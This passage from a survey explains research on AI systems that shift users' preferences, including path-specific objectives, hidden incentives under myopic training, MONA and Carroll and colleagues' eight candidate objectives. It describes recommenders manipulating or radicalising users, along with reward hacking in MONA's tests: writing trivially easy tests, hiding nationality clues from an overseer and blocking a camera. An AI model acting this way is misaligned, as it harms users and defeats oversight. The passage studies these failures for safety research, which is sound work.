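- U is the total reward, assuming that the system follows its current policy afterwards.

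The action therefore gets credit for what it achieves through the robust state but not for what it achieves by changing the delicate state. The substitution affects only the score, so the system still observes the user's actual preferences when it acts and can respond to them.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate Z(ā): simulate a trusted default policy, apply a rule for how preferences usually develop, or hold preferences at a recorded value. Holding them fixed is the easiest, but the system then serves what the user used to want, which risks preference lock-in. In every case, the estimate must not depend on the action under evaluation, since that would restore the path.

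The paper illustrates the idea with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is always open, but the ice cream melts on the way, so the agent earns only 1 point. The short path runs beside a river and earns 10 points, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river without losing points.

| Plan | Ordinary score | Path-specific score | Score with an 11-point penalty for pushing |
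|---|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Push, then take the short path | 10 | 0 | −1 |

The person's position is the delicate state. The second plan, pushing the person aside to take the short path, has a path-specific score of 0 because the calculation treats the person as still blocking the short path. The agent therefore takes the long path. A penalty for pushing would also work here, but only because everyone agrees on what to penalise. Nobody could write an equivalent penalty for every way of changing a person's politics.

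If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because the calculation now starts from the person's new position. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent with a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes pushed the person by accident and then used the open path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. Its average was 0.9 on the score that penalises pushing. They regard this flexibility as useful. A recommender with the same flexibility matches its recommendations to users' changed tastes, but it can also benefit from a change it caused by accident.

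The objective also doesn't penalize the push itself. Under the published payoffs, pushing the person and then taking the long path would score 1, the same as taking the long path straight away. A small penalty for delay would be enough to make pushing first score lower, but nothing in the score protects the person.

### The recommendation experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation that Krueger and colleagues built, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever the recommender shows them, and those who get good recommendations visit more often. Several recommenders train in parallel, each learning to predict what its users will click. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful ones, a procedure called population-based training. This selection favours recommenders whose users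 have become easy to predict.

The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty to the platform as robust. They changed only the score used to select recommenders, and tried three ways of estimating how preferences would have developed. The first held preferences at their starting values, the second simulated uniformly random recommendations, and the third assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type of article grows slightly at each step.

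Over 100 runs of 2,000 steps, all three versions reduced the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, though the one that simulated random recommendations reduced it slightly more. The paper plots the reduction but does not quantify it. Prediction accuracy stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Loyalty continued to change as before, which the researchers intended.

These losses are small compared with the engagement lost under the penalty method, although the two simulations are too different for a direct comparison. They are smaller partly because the path-specific objective did less to prevent preference drift. Preferences still drifted in every version, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommender chose articles at random. In this simulation any exposure increases interest, so a recommender that accurately predicts a user's favourite topic will show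 it often and strengthen the preference without any incentive to do so.

### Side effects and the need for a causal model

Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but not when someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people encounter influences from many directions and can think critically about them, but their own simulated users were not at all stable.

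Real users may not be stable either. The content someone finds most interesting, given their current outlook, might also radicalise them. A recommender that shows people what interests them would then radicalise them systematically, even though its objective doesn't reward the change. The paper leaves such cases to future work. It also notes that a single bad outcome can prove a system unstable, but there is no comparable test for stability. Anyone who relies on a path-specific objective therefore still has to measure how users' preferences change.

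Calculating the score is also difficult. Suppose a recommender suggests a documentary series, and the user adds it to a watchlist. The watchlist entry leads directly to later clicks, which should count towards the score. It also gradually changes the user's tastes, and clicks caused by that change should not count. The score therefore requires the clicks of someone who has the series on their watchlist but whose tastes developed as if they didn't, and no such person exists. A company could randomly choose which users see the suggestion, but the experiment would measure both effects together, because the same group would have the watchlist entry and the changed tastes.

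This is an example of a general result that Farquhar and colleagues take from earlier work on causality. Experiments alone cannot identify the path-specific effects the method needs, except for effects within a single step. The developer must also make assumptions about how the causes combine, which amount to a causal model of the user. A simulator satisfies these assumptions by construction, but real people may not.

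The researchers argue that even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive, because nothing the system does can alter the estimate. If so, a poor model of the user would make recommendations worse but wouldn't give the system an incentive to manipulate the user. But the argument depends on the diagram being correct. If a variable labelled robust, such as viewing history, partly reflects a person's tastes, the system can still gain by changing those tastes.

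The labels also involve a moral choice, as the paper acknowledges. Treating loyalty as robust assumes that a platform earns it through good service, but a platform can also get return visits by making itself hard to stop using. An auditor checking a company's claim to use a path-specific objective would have to examine what the company had left unprotected.

### Short horizons and hidden incentives

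A simpler way to remove the incentive to change users' preferences is to score the system only on its next step. Changing preferences improves the score at later steps, so a system trained to be myopic in this way should have no incentive to do it. This method needs no model of the user and no list of delicate variables. However, Krueger and colleagues found that making a system myopic is harder than it seems.

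Krueger and colleagues studied systems that change the data they later receive. A recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by ending up with more predictable users, either because it changes what individuals like or because it drives away the people who are hard to predict. They call an incentive "hidden" if the learning method would not lead a system to act on it, however long the training. Myopic training is supposed to hide the incentive to change users, but the incentive still exists, and a change in the training procedure can lead the system to act on it.

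The researchers tested this with a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now but raises it by a full point at the next step. A far-sighted agent should therefore cooperate, while a myopic one should always defect. A simple myopic learner almost always defected. When the researchers added population-based training, agents often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent rounds of selection. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but selection favoured agents that were benefiting from their earlier cooperation.

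Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed even without selection between agents. In three of five runs, a supposedly myopic agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so cooperation tends to coincide with the extra point earned by the previous action. Q-learning wrongly credited that point to the current action.

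In the recommendation simulation, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of people using the platform also changed faster and further. Compared with ordinarily trained recommenders of equal accuracy, these recommenders caused less change below 60% accuracy and more above it, which suggests that only fairly capable systems could exploit the incentive.

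Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from whatever it has changed. In the game, this reduced cooperation almost to the level of the simple myopic learner in most settings, although cooperation remained as high as 20% in one. Context swapping did not work well when Farquhar and colleagues tried it in the recommendation simulation. Preferences drifted less at first but more by the end, because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate.

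A company could reveal the same kind of incentive without population-based training. Suppose its engineers train recommenders on the next click but choose which version to release by comparing how many users are still active after three months. This selection is not myopic even though the training is, so over many releases it could favour versions that make users easier to retain. A rule requiring myopic training would therefore have to cover how companies choose between models, which outsiders rarely see.

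### How the horizon affects influence

Even a truly myopic system can influence its users. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues identify three effects of lengthening the optimisation horizon:

- It makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes ten steps, a system trained over five cannot learn to do it.
- It can make influence worthwhile. Changing a user may cost clicks at first and repay them only later.
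- It can expose the long-term costs of influence, which a short horizon leaves out of the score.

Their theorem about the second effect covers users who can be in two states, original and influenced, each with its own reward function. Every action has a predictable result, some reachable action moves the user to the influenced state, and the user can never return. The system maximises real-time reward, in which the user scores each step using the reward function they have at that step. Let r₁ be the average reward per step that some policy can earn in the long run once the user has changed, and r₀ the highest long-run average available without changing them. If r₁ exceeds r₀, every best-scoring policy influences the user once the horizon is long enough.

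The reason is the same as in the example of Bob, whom the system turns into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses a limited amount by changing the user, but it keeps gaining at every step. The theorem does not cover Bob's case, because he recovers when the system stops. It also does not show how long the horizon must be in a real product, or that training would find the policy.

Clickbait has the opposite pattern. In Carroll and colleagues' example, clickbait scores higher than ordinary content at first, but it leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, so they give lower scores from then on. A system with a horizon of one step always recommends clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. According to the paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

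A developer can't solve this problem by choosing an intermediate horizon. Influencing Bob yields a net gain in reward from the third step. If the damage from clickbait took ten steps to outweigh the extra clicks, a five-step horizon would reward both kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users, and that the right one depends on the domain.

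Clickbait also shows a danger in path-specific objectives, because removing a system's incentive to change something also removes its incentive to protect it. If a developer treated users' trust in the recommendations as delicate, the system would be scored as if that trust had followed its default course. Clickbait would then keep its high score however disillusioned real users became. Carroll and colleagues list clickbait among the cases in which scoring by users' natural preferences can still lead to undesirable influence.

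### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Short horizons also make systems less useful. A tutor that considers only the next answer has no reason to set a difficult exercise that will help next month. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind team also led by Sebastian Farquhar proposes myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, a way to keep the planning while training for one step at a time (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025).

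At each step, training favours the action with the highest rᴵ + rᴬ, where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. For example, a teacher could approve a difficult exercise, and an editor who knows that clickbait erodes trust could give it a low score. The overseer must judge the action without seeing its consequences, because learning from them would bring back the incentives of long-horizon training.

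Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control the current situation and its current scores, but not later ones. By this analysis, a chatbot would gain nothing from making a user dependent on it over many conversations to get better ratings afterwards, but it would still gain from swaying whoever approves its current answer. They also state that the method cannot solve sycophancy in individual replies, because flattery is rewarded within a single step.

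MONA prevented multi-step cheating in all three of the paper's tests, none of which involved influencing users. In one, a language model wrote tests for computer code and then the code itself, and under ordinary training it learned to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. In another, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on them, and under ordinary training it learned to hide clues about nationality in the summaries. The third was a small grid game in which an agent could block a camera and score twice.

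In one variation of the loan test, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the results of letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision. The cheating returned because the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. Similarly, a company that approved recommendations because simulated users later clicked more would probably restore the recommender's incentive to change users.

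The approval therefore has to come from someone's foresight, so the system won't learn good strategies that its overseers fail to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues considered the method unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intended it for much more capable ones. They also acknowledged that it offers no guarantee, since an agent may stumble on a harmful strategy whose first steps happen to score well.

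In a small follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) returned to the grid game to examine what happens when the overseer is imperfect. In the original team's published data, agents with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while agents trained with MONA and perfect approval never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best agent trained this way never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

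Heath's results are weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. The paper notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Heath did not test influence on users, but proposes a future test with recommenders that gradually shift users' preferences. Heath thinks the main difficulty would be building an approval signal that captures what is valuable to users and not just what engages them.

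## Choosing which version of a user's preferences the system serves

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her fast food. Refusing would serve the preferences she had when she gave the first instruction, while placing the order would serve the ones she has now, when she is hungry.

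Carroll and colleagues open their 2024 paper with this case, then consider a harder version in which the developer trains the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well, so Alice ends up eating badly without guilt. She approves of what the assistant did, although the Alice who first asked for help would have been horrified.

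Any training objective needs someone's preferences to score the assistant's actions, so a developer who shortens the horizon or uses a path-specific score still has to choose which preferences to use. The developer can use the preferences Alice had in the past, has now, will have later, or would have had in circumstances that never arise.

### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives within their dynamic-reward model. In the table, "inaction" is the model's baseline, in which the system does nothing at every step.

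| Objective | How it scores the system | Motive | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user at each step scores that step | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards turning users into people who give higher scores |
| Final | The user at the end scores every step | People often judge better in hindsight | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| Initial | The user at the start scores every step | A system that ignores changes in the user should have no reason to cause them | Locks in old preferences, and can still change the user |
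| Natural shifts | The user as they would be by then under inaction scores each step | People should develop without the system's steering | Cannot aim for anything better than the natural course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the user's preferences must develop exactly as under inaction | Once influence is impossible, the system can safely serve the present user | Often permits only inaction |
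| Myopic | The present user scores the next step, and nothing later counts | A system that ignores the future gains nothing by shaping it | Some influence pays off at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged | One chosen version scores every step | Someone knows which version is right | Someone has to choose, and the system may still push the user away from that version |
| Unanimity (ParetoUD) | Every possible version must score the system at least as high as inaction | Influence is acceptable if no version objects | Often permits only inaction |

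Many existing methods resemble one of these rows. Carroll and colleagues place two methods under natural shifts: their own earlier penalty on preference shifts, and path-specific objectives. Idealised preferences, such as those a person would have with full information, fall under the privileged objective.

The timing of ratings can affect which version of a user's preferences a chatbot serves. If users rate each reply as they read it, and the developer trains for the highest total over a conversation, the objective is close to real-time. If users give one rating when the conversation ends, the objective is close to final.

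These matches are loose, and they hold only if the system can infer a user's state of mind from what it observes, different people change in the same ways, and training covers enough kinds of people. Otherwise, the learned reward blends the preferences of many people in different states of mind, and the system serves a mixture that matches no real user.

### Serving the initial preferences

Holding a system to the preferences a user had at the start can lead to preference lock-in. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose developer records a client's initial preferences and then trains the chatbot to satisfy them over long simulated conversations. If the client initially defended unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot learns to encourage them, even if he would soon have begun to question them.

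The same thing happens if Bob, the user whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, is already one when the developer records his preferences. The system then shows him conspiracy theories at every step. If he loses interest by chance, it draws him back in against his current preferences. Recording his preferences again every few months may not help, because the system will have kept him a conspiracy theorist and he will say that he wants to stay one.

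Serving initial preferences can also push people away from them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit that they call the writer's curse. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will turn against that life.

In the paper, the poet scores each step of his new life at −10. Suppose the ambitious Derek would score those same steps at +10, and both would score life without poetry at 0. The objective counts only the ambitious Derek's scores, so ten steps as a poet total +100, although the poet's own scores would total −100. The best policy is to make Derek a poet and keep encouraging him, even though this destroys the ambition that the objective was supposed to serve. The best policy would be the same if the poet scored each step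 at −1,000, because his scores don't count.

Derek has given up his ambition as a poet, so the assistant would be making him miserable for the sake of something he no longer wants. That is a problem even if he never asked to be happy, and even though people do sacrifice happiness for their work.

Basing the scores on natural preferences gives the same result here, because Derek would have remained ambitious without the assistant, so his natural preferences are his initial ones. The penalised objective from 2022 does no better with these numbers. With equal weights on his present, initial and natural preferences, each step as a poet scores −10 + 10 + 10 = +10, which is still more than 0.

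### Serving the final preferences

Judging a system in hindsight is appealing because people learn from experience and often regret what they once wanted. The final-preferences objective handles clickbait well, for instance, because users who become disillusioned with a feed score it badly. But it gives no weight to what the user wanted before the system influenced them. With a horizon of a single step, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist earns +100 by his new preferences, while leaving him alone earns +10. Under the real-time objective, influencing him only began to earn more than leaving him alone at the third step.

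Derek fares even worse here. The best policy under this objective is to keep him writing poetry until the last step and then stop encouraging him. His old ambition then returns, and he looks back with approval on a life he disliked while living it.

Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to this objective, because raters score a whole answer from the point of view they hold after reading it. They admit that this stretches the idea of preference change, because only the reader's opinion of one answer shifts. They also list RLHF under the myopic objective, treating a whole reply as one step. The comparison offers an explanation of sycophancy, but it isn't evidence that RLHF produces chatbots that change what people want in the long run.

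### Forbidding any departure from the baseline

The constrained objective allows only policies under which the user's states of mind are as likely to follow any given course as they would be if the system did nothing. This rules out converting Bob. Among the allowed policies, the system picks the one with the highest real-time reward.

The constraint is extremely strict because a user's state includes beliefs and emotions. A reply that informs or cheers someone up breaks the rule if it affects how they evaluate the system. Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policy under each objective for five examples: Bob, Derek, clickbait, the tired Diana with her AI personal trainer, and a man who drinks too little water. For all five, the policy they list under this constraint is the default action.

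Kanwal and Tran propose a softer version that limits total influence, and they add a second limit on the gap from the baseline at any single step. Both limits could be above zero, so a tutor could slowly change a pupil's preferences. But their measure compares average preferences. If a system were equally likely to push someone towards either of two opposite extremes, the average might not move, and the system would stay within both limits. The stricter constraint would rule this out, because it compares the full range of outcomes and their probabilities.

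### Requiring every version to agree

A system that maximizes real-time reward can act against what a user wants both before and after it influences them. In an example by Carroll and colleagues, the user's original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the influenced self scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves prefer inaction. Yet over three steps, inaction earns 15, while influencing the user twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system influences the user only because the influenced self gives higher scores.

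Carroll and colleagues propose a unanimity rule that would prevent this. Their name for it is ParetoUD, where UD stands for unambiguous desirability. For each version θ of the user, add up the scores that this version would give to everything that happens under a policy π:

EU_θ(π) = E_π[Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

The policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

where π_noop is the inaction policy and Θ contains every version of the user that some policy could bring about. Inaction always meets this condition, so the rule adds a second one, Pareto efficiency. The system must choose a policy that it could not improve for one version without making it worse for another, while keeping to the first condition.

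In Bob's case, suppose the system shows him conspiracy theories in k of three steps and does nothing in the rest.

- Original Bob's total is 10(3 − k) − 100k, which is 30 − 110k.
- Changed Bob's total is 100k − 100(3 − k), which is 200k − 300.

Inaction means k = 0, with totals of 30 and −300. Changed Bob gains from every exposure, but each one lowers original Bob's total by 110 points, so original Bob vetoes any policy with k above zero. Exposing Bob only occasionally, at random, doesn't avoid the veto, because the expected number of exposures is still positive. Raising changed Bob's score for an exposure from 100 to a million wouldn't avoid it either. The rule never offsets one version's loss with another's gain, so their scores don't have to be on the same scale. This is its main advantage over adding the scores up, but it also means that one version's objection is enough to keep the system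 inactive.

The veto extends to versions of the user that only manipulation could produce. If a system could make Bob distrust doctors, that version of him can veto a reminder about a check-up, even if the system never causes that distrust.

The rule can require the system to act. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system can persuade them to choose either career. Every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the rule requires the system to persuade them. It doesn't determine which career the system should favor, which Carroll and colleagues leave to an arbitrary tie-break or to future work on dividing the gains fairly between the versions.

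In the most direct reply to this proposal, Kanwal and Tran object that it would often recommend inaction and that alignment becomes trivial without a standard for evaluating preference change. They slightly overstate the case when they say that inaction always satisfies the rule, since it always satisfies the first condition but fails the second in Taylor's case. Their wider point holds, because the rule works only where a person's possible selves already agree, which is where a developer least needs guidance.

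The unanimity rule can also select influence that looks like manipulation. In the last of the five examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. An AI system can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, and he then drinks two. The rule selects this policy because every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one, and each version's own anxiety counts equally against both options, so it doesn't affect the comparison. But Charlie's score for his own life falls from −1 per step to −5. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess, although elsewhere they say the rule guarantees no harm to any version of the user.

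### How much depends on the examples and the baseline

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing undesirable influence or are impractically cautious. Their five examples provide better evidence of undesirable influence than of impractical caution. They label each resulting policy as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess, and warn that readers may disagree. By these labels, six of the objectives produce at least one clearly undesirable policy, though real-time reward, one of the six, does so only in Bob's case. The other two, the constrained objective and the unanimity rule, never do, and the authors mark the constrained objective as acceptable or roughly acceptable in all five examples.

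The charge of excessive caution therefore needs other support. Taylor's case supports the charge against the constrained objective, which would leave Taylor stuck against the wishes of every version of Taylor. The charge against the unanimity rule rests on services such as tutoring and therapy, which are meant to influence the user and where some version of the user is likely to object. How many real services are like that is an empirical question, and invented examples can't answer it because they can show only that an objective fails somewhere.

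The mathematical match between Bob's case and Diana's counts against any objective that depends only on the model's structure, including ones nobody has proposed yet. Carroll and colleagues concede that this depends partly on what the model leaves out. If the model also included how the system changes each person, the two cases might no longer match.

Several of the objectives also need a meaningful form of inaction. For clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default because a site ranked by upvotes would show it, though they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. The choice matters a great deal because a different default can keep the clickbait in place. If a platform already runs on clickbait and an auditor takes that as the baseline, the version of the user who is not yet disillusioned scores clickbait above news and would veto the switch to news, so the clickbait would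 stay under the unanimity rule.

In Alice's case too, the rule selects the default, which is whatever the developer labelled as doing nothing. If the default is to ignore her new request, the Alice who wanted to be healthy vetoes the order. If the default is to do whatever she asks, the hungry Alice vetoes a refusal.

Carroll and colleagues reply that where inaction is hard to define, developers should be more careful about influence. Kanwal and Tran would choose the baseline to suit the setting, such as a human tutor for an educational system. They add that a baseline of no intervention is suitable for limiting manipulation, but not when a person is already on a harmful course, such as addiction. A company that chooses its own baseline can make almost any product look harmless, so a regulator using such a rule would have to set the baseline itself.

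### Judging how preferences change

The problem in Charlie's case seems to be that the system frightened him, which suggests that it is not enough to consider whose preferences the system serves. Ammann, whose work Carroll and colleagues cite, argues for judging the process by which values change. Ammann's online series *The Value Change Problem* rests on three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how values change. An aligned system must therefore neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* summarizes the same argument.

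This account explains what is wrong with lock-in. Even if the therapy chatbot did not change its client, it stood in the way of a change he would have reached through his own thinking. The account also gives a reason to treat Bob and Diana differently without ranking their preferences, if deceptive material converts Bob while Diana gets a reminder she is free to ignore.

It is hard to say what makes a process legitimate. Ammann appeals to self-determination in a preliminary account, but acknowledges that this alone is not enough. Self-determination does not settle Alice's case, because she freely bound her later self, who just as freely wants to be released.

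Consent has a similar weakness. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes users who agree to things they would never have approved without their relationship with an AI system. Training had led the system to cultivate their trust, because trusting users are easier to assist, but it did not coerce them. A rule that accepts any change the user agreed to would therefore allow this system.

Kanwal and Tran offer a narrower test that they call epistemic integrity. It requires that the expected error in each factual belief on which a person's preferences depend does not grow from one step to the next. If the conspiracy theories are false, the test rules out converting Bob but not nudging Diana. For Charlie, the result depends on whether the warnings exaggerate the danger. The test is easier to enforce than a rule based on the baseline, because an auditor could check a system's factual claims without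 knowing what its users would otherwise have come to want. But it covers only factual error, so a system could still steer people by selecting true statements that favour one side, or by appealing to vanity or loneliness.

Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that each version of the user can also score the change from one version to another. Charlie could then object to being frightened as well as to being thirsty. A developer would have to learn these preferences too, and know how each change came about.

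Records of people's choices are unlikely to show which version of their preferences a system should serve. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 participants who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which were the same every time. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, and more often when the comparison was difficult. Models trained on the least consistent participants' answers had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher than models trained on the most consistent participants' answers, depending on the method.

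About half the participants belonged to groups that tended to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A developer should probably keep their earlier answers if they were tired, and otherwise the later ones. Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices alone which explanation applied to a given person.

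The participants were members of the public judging imaginary cases, and many others dropped out before the third session, so the percentages may not apply to what people want from a chatbot. Still, their answers varied even though no AI system was trying to influence them. A company that compares a user's choices before and after a month with its product would have to separate the product's effect from this background variation.

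Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. Alice's assistant could ask whether she has new advice from her doctor or is just hungry. A friend could often decide what to do from her answer, but a system trained on her satisfaction could learn to phrase the question so that she is more likely to give the answer that leads to higher satisfaction.

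## Judging systems by what users endorse on reflection

Alice, who told her assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food and later ordered some anyway, might be able to decide for herself which request it should follow. She wants the burger, but she may also wish that she didn't. If a developer knew which of her wants she stands by after thinking about them, it could train the assistant to serve those. An auditor could also ask her, after some months, whether she approves of how the assistant has changed her tastes.

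### Wanting to want something

Philosophers call a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire, following Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt's best-known example is a drug addict who craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving. Frankfurt thought that this ability to want to act on one desire rather than another is what makes someone a person.

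Preferences about one's own preferences are also called meta-preferences. In Ashton and Franklin's terms, a film that someone enjoys but wishes they didn't is a guilty pleasure, and exercise that someone dislikes but wishes they didn't is a guilty hatred. A recommender that learns only from clicks can't distinguish a guilty pleasure from any other pleasure, because the user clicks on both. Someone can have a guilty pleasure without wanting to lose it, so Ashton and Franklin treat wishes about one's future preferences separately. They also recognise "preference-change preferences", which concern how a preference is changed. Someone may hope to enjoy exercise one day and welcome encouragement from a friend, but object to an app that makes them ashamed of their body.

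Reflective endorsement is a person's approval, after informed consideration, of a preference or of how they came to have it. This requires more than a meta-preference. For example, a woman may feel embarrassed about watching a soap opera only because her friends mock it. After thinking it over, she may stop feeling embarrassed and continue to watch it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition (2004) takes this idea to its extreme. A powerful AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be, and would act where those wishes agree. Nobody can ask these improved people what they want, so the system's prediction would replace their answer. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, say it is far from clear how to put such abstract principles into practice. They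 see a partial solution in serving the preferences a person would have with better information. That works when people change their minds because they learned something. But people's preferences also change through drift, deliberate self-transformation, or adaptation to an oppressive or addictive environment. In those cases, their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones, and more information would not show which to serve.

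### Ashton and Franklin's argument

Ashton and Franklin argue that nobody can solve preference manipulation in recommender systems without learning users' meta-preferences. Their argument has five steps:

1. A recommender that keeps learning from its users can change their preferences, and its training can reward it for doing so.
2. Users welcome some of these changes and object to others.
3. A recommender can cause both kinds of change in the same way, so tracing causes doesn't separate them.
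4. They differ in whether they fit what users want to want, and the ways in which users are willing to change.
5. A safeguard that ignores meta-preferences will therefore allow some unwelcome changes or prevent some welcome ones.

The third step is convincing. Two people who dislike mushrooms could watch the same cookery videos and both come to like mushrooms, even though only one had hoped to. The fourth step is less convincing, because other facts can also distinguish good changes from bad ones. If the videos made false claims about the health benefits of mushrooms, an auditor could object without knowing what either viewer had hoped for.

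The conclusion also applies better to some safeguards than to others. A penalty on preference shifts counts against a recommender that gives the mushroom-hater the taste he wants, while a path-specific objective doesn't, but it gives the system no reason to help him acquire that taste. Ashton and Franklin would still consider this a failure, since they think it is bad to leave people trapped in preferences they want to escape.

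They suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change the user's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. To do this, the recommender would have to forecast the change, which is also the difficult part of the penalty method. They also suggest an approach that needs no forecast. The recommender could tell a user that it thinks she likes 1970s musicals, for example, and treat her recent viewing as an anomaly if she disagrees.

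Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could get around this by changing the user's meta-preferences first, and the user would then consent. They cite work suggesting that meta-preferences are relatively stable. A nearby fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish. They leave open how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences, but a companion chatbot that talks to someone every day for a year has far more opportunity to do so than a restaurant.

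### A formal test, and how a manipulated user can pass it

Kanwal and Tran turn reflective endorsement into a condition that a system's behaviour must meet:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

- τ is the whole trajectory: the states of the world, the person's preferences and beliefs, the system's actions, and the way it presented them, from start to finish.
- θ_T is the person's preferences at the final time T.
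- D_refl is the person's dissatisfaction with the trajectory, judged by those final preferences. It is high if they think that some readily available change to the trajectory would have been better.
- ε_refl is the highest dissatisfaction that the designer tolerates.

The test allows for short-term discomfort. A student who resented a demanding tutor in March can approve of the whole course in June. But the test has the same weakness as the final-preferences objective, because a system can change the person who will judge it.

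Kanwal and Tran leave the exact form of D_refl open. For Bob, the user whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, a simple choice is the difference between the highest total score he could have had over three steps and the total score he got, both calculated using his preferences at the end.

| What the system does | Who judges | Total | Best possible total | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
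| Nothing at any step | Original Bob | +30 | +30 | 0 |
| One exposure, then nothing | Original Bob | −80 | +30 | 110 |
| Exposure at every step | Changed Bob | +300 | +300 | 0 |

A system that keeps Bob converted passes with a tolerance of zero, while one that exposes him once and lets him recover passes only if the tolerance is at least 110.

Waiting before asking Bob would help, because he recovers when the system stops. After one further step without exposure, he would have his original preferences again and would score the fully converted trajectory at −290, compared with the +40 he could have had. If the conversion were permanent, waiting would change nothing, so a delay reveals only influence that wears off. Kanwal and Tran note that a designer could require endorsement over a period instead of at one moment, and say they chose a single moment for simplicity.

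Their paper has four other constraints. Bounded influence, which caps how far a system may move someone from the baseline, does the most to repair the test because it applies whether or not Bob approves afterwards. Below the cap, however, a system can still change people in ways that make them approve of the change. Epistemic integrity, which forbids increasing factual error, would block Bob's conversion only if the system relied on falsehoods.

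The inner coherence constraint limits the total conflict over time between a person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values, but it doesn't specify which of these should change. The assistant that taught Alice to eat badly without guilt would do well by this measure, because she would no longer feel torn.

The remaining constraint, empowerment under uncertainty, requires a system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what they want. It offers less protection once the system is confident, and a system can become confident by making the person predictable.

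Kanwal and Tran call all five constraints meta-preferences, but designers choose the constraints and set their tolerances. None of the constraints requires anyone to find out which changes the user wanted before the system began to influence that user.

### Asking users what they want to see

Any test of endorsement requires collecting people's judgements, and the easiest way is to ask about one item at a time. Franklin and colleagues reported in 2022 that companies had largely given up recommenders based on users' ratings, because ratings were worse at predicting behaviour. That is a weak reason to ignore ratings if the aim is to serve what people endorse, because ratings should predict clicks poorly if people often click on things they would rather not see.

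*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested how far clicks and stated wishes diverge on Twitter. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten latest from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

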